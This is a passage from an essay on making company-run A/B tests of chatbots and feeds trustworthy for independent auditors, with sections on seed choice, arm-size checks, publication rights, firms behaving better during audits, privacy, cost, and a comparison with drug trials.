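However, whoever chooses the seed can try many and keep the one that suits them best. Microsoft does this for a good reason when it assigns whole organisations to versions of its software. *Why Tenant-Randomized A/B Test is Challenging and Tenant-Pairing May Not Work* describes Microsoft's SeedFinder tool, which tries hundreds of seeds and picks the one that makes the arms most alike on earlier data. A company could use the same method to make the arms different. The most favourable of 500 seeds would typically put them about 3 standard errors apart on the measure the company used to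 compare seeds. With 40,000 people per arm, that is about 0.02 standard deviations, as large as the effect in the hypothetical audit of emotional dependence. But the company would probably have only usage logs to go on. If these had a correlation of 0.3 with the final survey scores, the scores would shift by only about 0.006 standard deviations.

The auditor can prevent this by supplying the seed, as election officials do when they choose ballots to check. For its 2025 audit, Colorado rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting and fed the digits into open-source software, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). The Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* explains that members of the public help roll the dice there and that observers can reproduce the sample.

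*Randomness Beacon Applications* (Brandão, 2021) points out that public randomness must go with a precisely specified procedure. If a company could edit the list of users after seeing the random seed, it could still influence who ended up in each arm of the test. The company should therefore give the auditor hashes of the list and the assignment code before the seed is generated.

Before the real test, the auditor can ask for an A/A test, a trial in which both arms get the same version. At the usual 5% threshold, about 5% of such trials should show a significant difference. Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* describes how the company simulates hundreds of them by splitting old logs with new seeds, which affects no users. In a typical product, 10–15% of the metrics failed this check. One failed because the logs credited a single user with more than a million duplicate clicks. Those clicks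 added so much noise that none of 200 simulated trials came close to a significant result, and they could have hidden a real effect too. A live A/A test can also reveal faults in how users are assigned to the arms, but neither live nor simulated A/A tests can detect a fault that only version B causes.

### Checking the size of the arms

Counting the users in each arm can reveal such a fault. Suppose the company intended an equal split and reports 50,000 users in arm A and 48,900 in arm B. An exactly equal split would put 49,450 in each. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts are from that:

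χ² = (50,000 − 49,450)² / 49,450 + (48,900 − 49,450)² / 49,450 ≈ 12.2

A fair split would produce a gap at least this large about once in 2,100 tests (p ≈ 0.00047). That is just below the 0.0005 threshold at which Microsoft raises an alarm, according to its *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*. A split of 500 and 489 users would have the same proportions but be unremarkable, since 73% of fair splits of that size would be at least as uneven.

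Even in a test of this size, losing 1,100 people, about 2% of arm B, could hide the entire effect on emotional dependence if the missing people were unusually attached to the chatbot. Unequal dropout from a survey can cause the same problem.

Something similar happened when Microsoft's MSN tested a rotating display of 16 items instead of 12. The longer display seemed to reduce engagement, but the test groups were not the sizes they should have been. Some people had used the longer display so much that software mistook them for bots and removed them from the analysis. Once Microsoft fixed this error, the result reversed. A chatbot audit could easily lose its heaviest users in the same way.

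About 6% of Microsoft's tests fail the arm-size check, so a failure is a reason to investigate rather than evidence of cheating. A dishonest company could pass the check by removing the same number of carefully chosen people from each arm. To prevent this, the auditor should keep the original assignment list and require the company to account for everyone on it.

### Measurement, analysis and publication

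The auditor should write the survey, host it and receive the answers directly. The company may have to send the invitations, but it should send both arms the same wording at the same time, with the same number of reminders.

The auditor still needs the company's logs to measure behaviour, but it can check them against the activity of its own accounts. If one of these accounts sent 40 messages on Tuesday, the log should show 40. Such checks are useful even when the company is honest, because shared data can contain errors. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) notes that such errors have undermined published research.

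Automatic measures of harmful content are easier to manipulate than surveys. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) considers a platform that swaps harmful items for variants that do the same harm but get a better audit score, such as a post with a misspelled slur. It proposes publishing groups of equivalent items in advance and scoring each item as if it were the worst in its group. So far the evidence comes only from simulations with artificial data.

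The auditor can write the analysis code before the test and try it on invented data. The code should then run unchanged on the real data in a secure environment, like those available to vetted researchers in the EU. A log of every run would show whether anyone had tried other analyses first. The company could also deposit a hash of each day's records, so that it couldn't rewrite them undetected after seeing the results.

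Contracts for medical trials show why the right to publish should be in writing. In *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) obtained documents for 42 trials with industry involvement that Danish ethics committees had approved. Of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored, 29 restricted the investigators' right to publish. In 13 of the 42, investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments on a draft, and in 23 the sponsor could stop the trial for any reason. None of the consent documents mentioned the limits on publication.

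An audit agreement could give the company 30 days to point out errors and confidential details, after which the auditor could publish without its approval. The company must be able to stop a test that is harming people or breaking the service, but it should have to explain why, and the auditor should be free to publish the results up to that point. Otherwise the company could stop any test whose results were likely to make it look bad.

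### Companies that behave better during an audit

Even a flawless test can mislead if the company improves its product only while an auditor is watching. Meta did something similar in Japan, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025). Japanese regulators were checking for scams by searching Meta's public library of adverts. Meta employees identified the most common search terms, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted adverts that looked fraudulent. According to internal documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta later added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators.

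Meta replied that this was not misleading, because it had removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. That did protect people from those adverts. But Meta had cleaned up the same searches that regulators were using, so the results of those searches no longer indicated how common scams were elsewhere.

A company may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Godinot and colleagues consider an algorithm that makes yes-or-no decisions about people, and an auditor who checks whether two groups get a yes equally often. The auditor submits 200 cases from each group. If the gap is one percentage point above the permitted limit, the company can hide the excess by changing two answers (0.01 × 200).

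*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a platform can manipulate an audit more easily when it knows all the auditor's queries before it has to answer. Godinot and colleagues would therefore make the company answer a much larger set of cases, and the auditor would use a cryptographic method to retrieve only some of the answers without revealing which. The company would then have to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, and the auditor could catch this by including cases it already knows the true answers to. If the auditor includes 20 such cases and the company can't recognise them, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching a company that falsifies 2 answers in 400, but an 88% chance if it falsifies 40.

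An influence audit could use this idea by having the company assign a million users to the two versions without knowing which 80,000 the auditor would survey. To be sure of giving the surveyed users special treatment, the company would have to give it to all million. This would work for a change that is probably harmless, but if the new version might do harm, all million users would have to consent.

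The company could still make both versions milder for everyone in the test. Auditors can check for this by comparing the test's control group with ordinary users who have installed a browser extension. They can also reanalyse tests that finished before the company knew about the audit.

More elaborate technology also has drawbacks. Cryptographic proofs can show that a company ran the right model without revealing it, but they often need a lot of computing power and the company's active cooperation. Secure hardware requires trust in its manufacturer. Harpenau and colleagues conclude that audits done with a platform's support depend on the platform's good faith or on adequate penalties for dishonesty. There is some precedent for penalties. According to Stravato Emes, €40 million of the EU's fine on X was for failing to give researchers data.

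### Security, privacy and cost

Companies have good reason to be wary of letting outsiders into their systems, since a careless auditor could expose private conversations or disrupt the service. As Knott and colleagues argue, trade secrets in the code can stay hidden, but an auditor also needs the version logs and the list of other experiments to verify the test. A company may well call these records confidential, and *Seeing in the dark* notes that researchers have been refused data on such grounds. One compromise is to give the auditor only the records' hashes and dates, and have an inspector bound by a confidentiality agreement examine the contents at the company's offices.

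To protect users' privacy, the auditor can send queries to data that stay on the company's servers, as the Christchurch Call initiative proposed. Even totals can reveal information about individuals if someone compares enough of them. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to each answer, but the noise makes effects harder to detect. Harpenau and colleagues describe a proposed audit of how a platform delivers content to different groups, where the noise would require a sample about four times as large. At that rate, the audit of emotional dependence would need 160,000 completed surveys per arm instead of 40,000.

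The company should disclose how much noise it adds, because too much could hide a real harm. Replacing users' records with artificial ones that have similar statistics is even riskier, because it has given unreliable results in at least some cases. An influence audit would do better to analyse the real records in a secure environment and add noise only to what leaves it.

The lost revenue is likely to be small for a large company. Hiding like counts reduced Instagram's revenue by about 1%. If an audit reduced revenue from 0.1% of Meta's users by the same percentage for four weeks, the company would lose about $126,000, based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Engineers' time could easily cost more, especially if they had to build a new version. For a small company, that expense could be a serious burden.

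### The comparison with drug trials

Knott and colleagues compare their proposal to medical trials, which test commercial products on consenting people under close oversight. Drug companies run many of these trials themselves, and regulators still rely on the results. An experiment can therefore be useful even when the company running it wants a particular result.

But even with rules, trial results still tend to favour the sponsor. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report benefits and less likely to find harms (*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*). A 2017 update covering more than 8,000 trials reached similar conclusions to earlier reviews (*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*). Among highly cited trials, the results favoured the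 sponsor's product in 92% of those with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding (*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*).

Company-funded drug trials may produce favourable results simply because companies pay for trials of drugs that they expect to work. However, *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* also attributes these results to biased designs, comparisons that favour the sponsor's drug, and selective reporting. The medical journal *JAMA* responded by requiring academics to analyse the data independently.

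An online platform has even more control over its tests than a drug company has over its trials. In most drug trials, doctors at several hospitals give patients the treatment and record the results, and the manufacturer can't alter a pill once a patient has it. A platform delivers both versions from its own servers, can change them at any time and records much of the outcome itself. An audit therefore needs version logs and planted accounts, which drug trials mostly don't need.

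The results also go out of date sooner than a drug trial's, because a chatbot may change within months while a drug can stay the same for decades. Other researchers can buy the drug and repeat the trial, but outsiders can't repeat a test of last year's feed unless the company has kept that version.

Drug companies and platforms differ most in their incentives. A drug company normally can't sell a new medicine until its trial results have convinced a regulator, so it has a strong reason to run trials that the regulator will trust. A platform can usually launch a new feed or chatbot without such evidence, so an audit can lead to it losing a product but rarely helps it launch one. Lawmakers could change this by requiring an independently verified test before the launch of features that pose a serious risk. This would delay every such feature, including those that turned out to be harmless.
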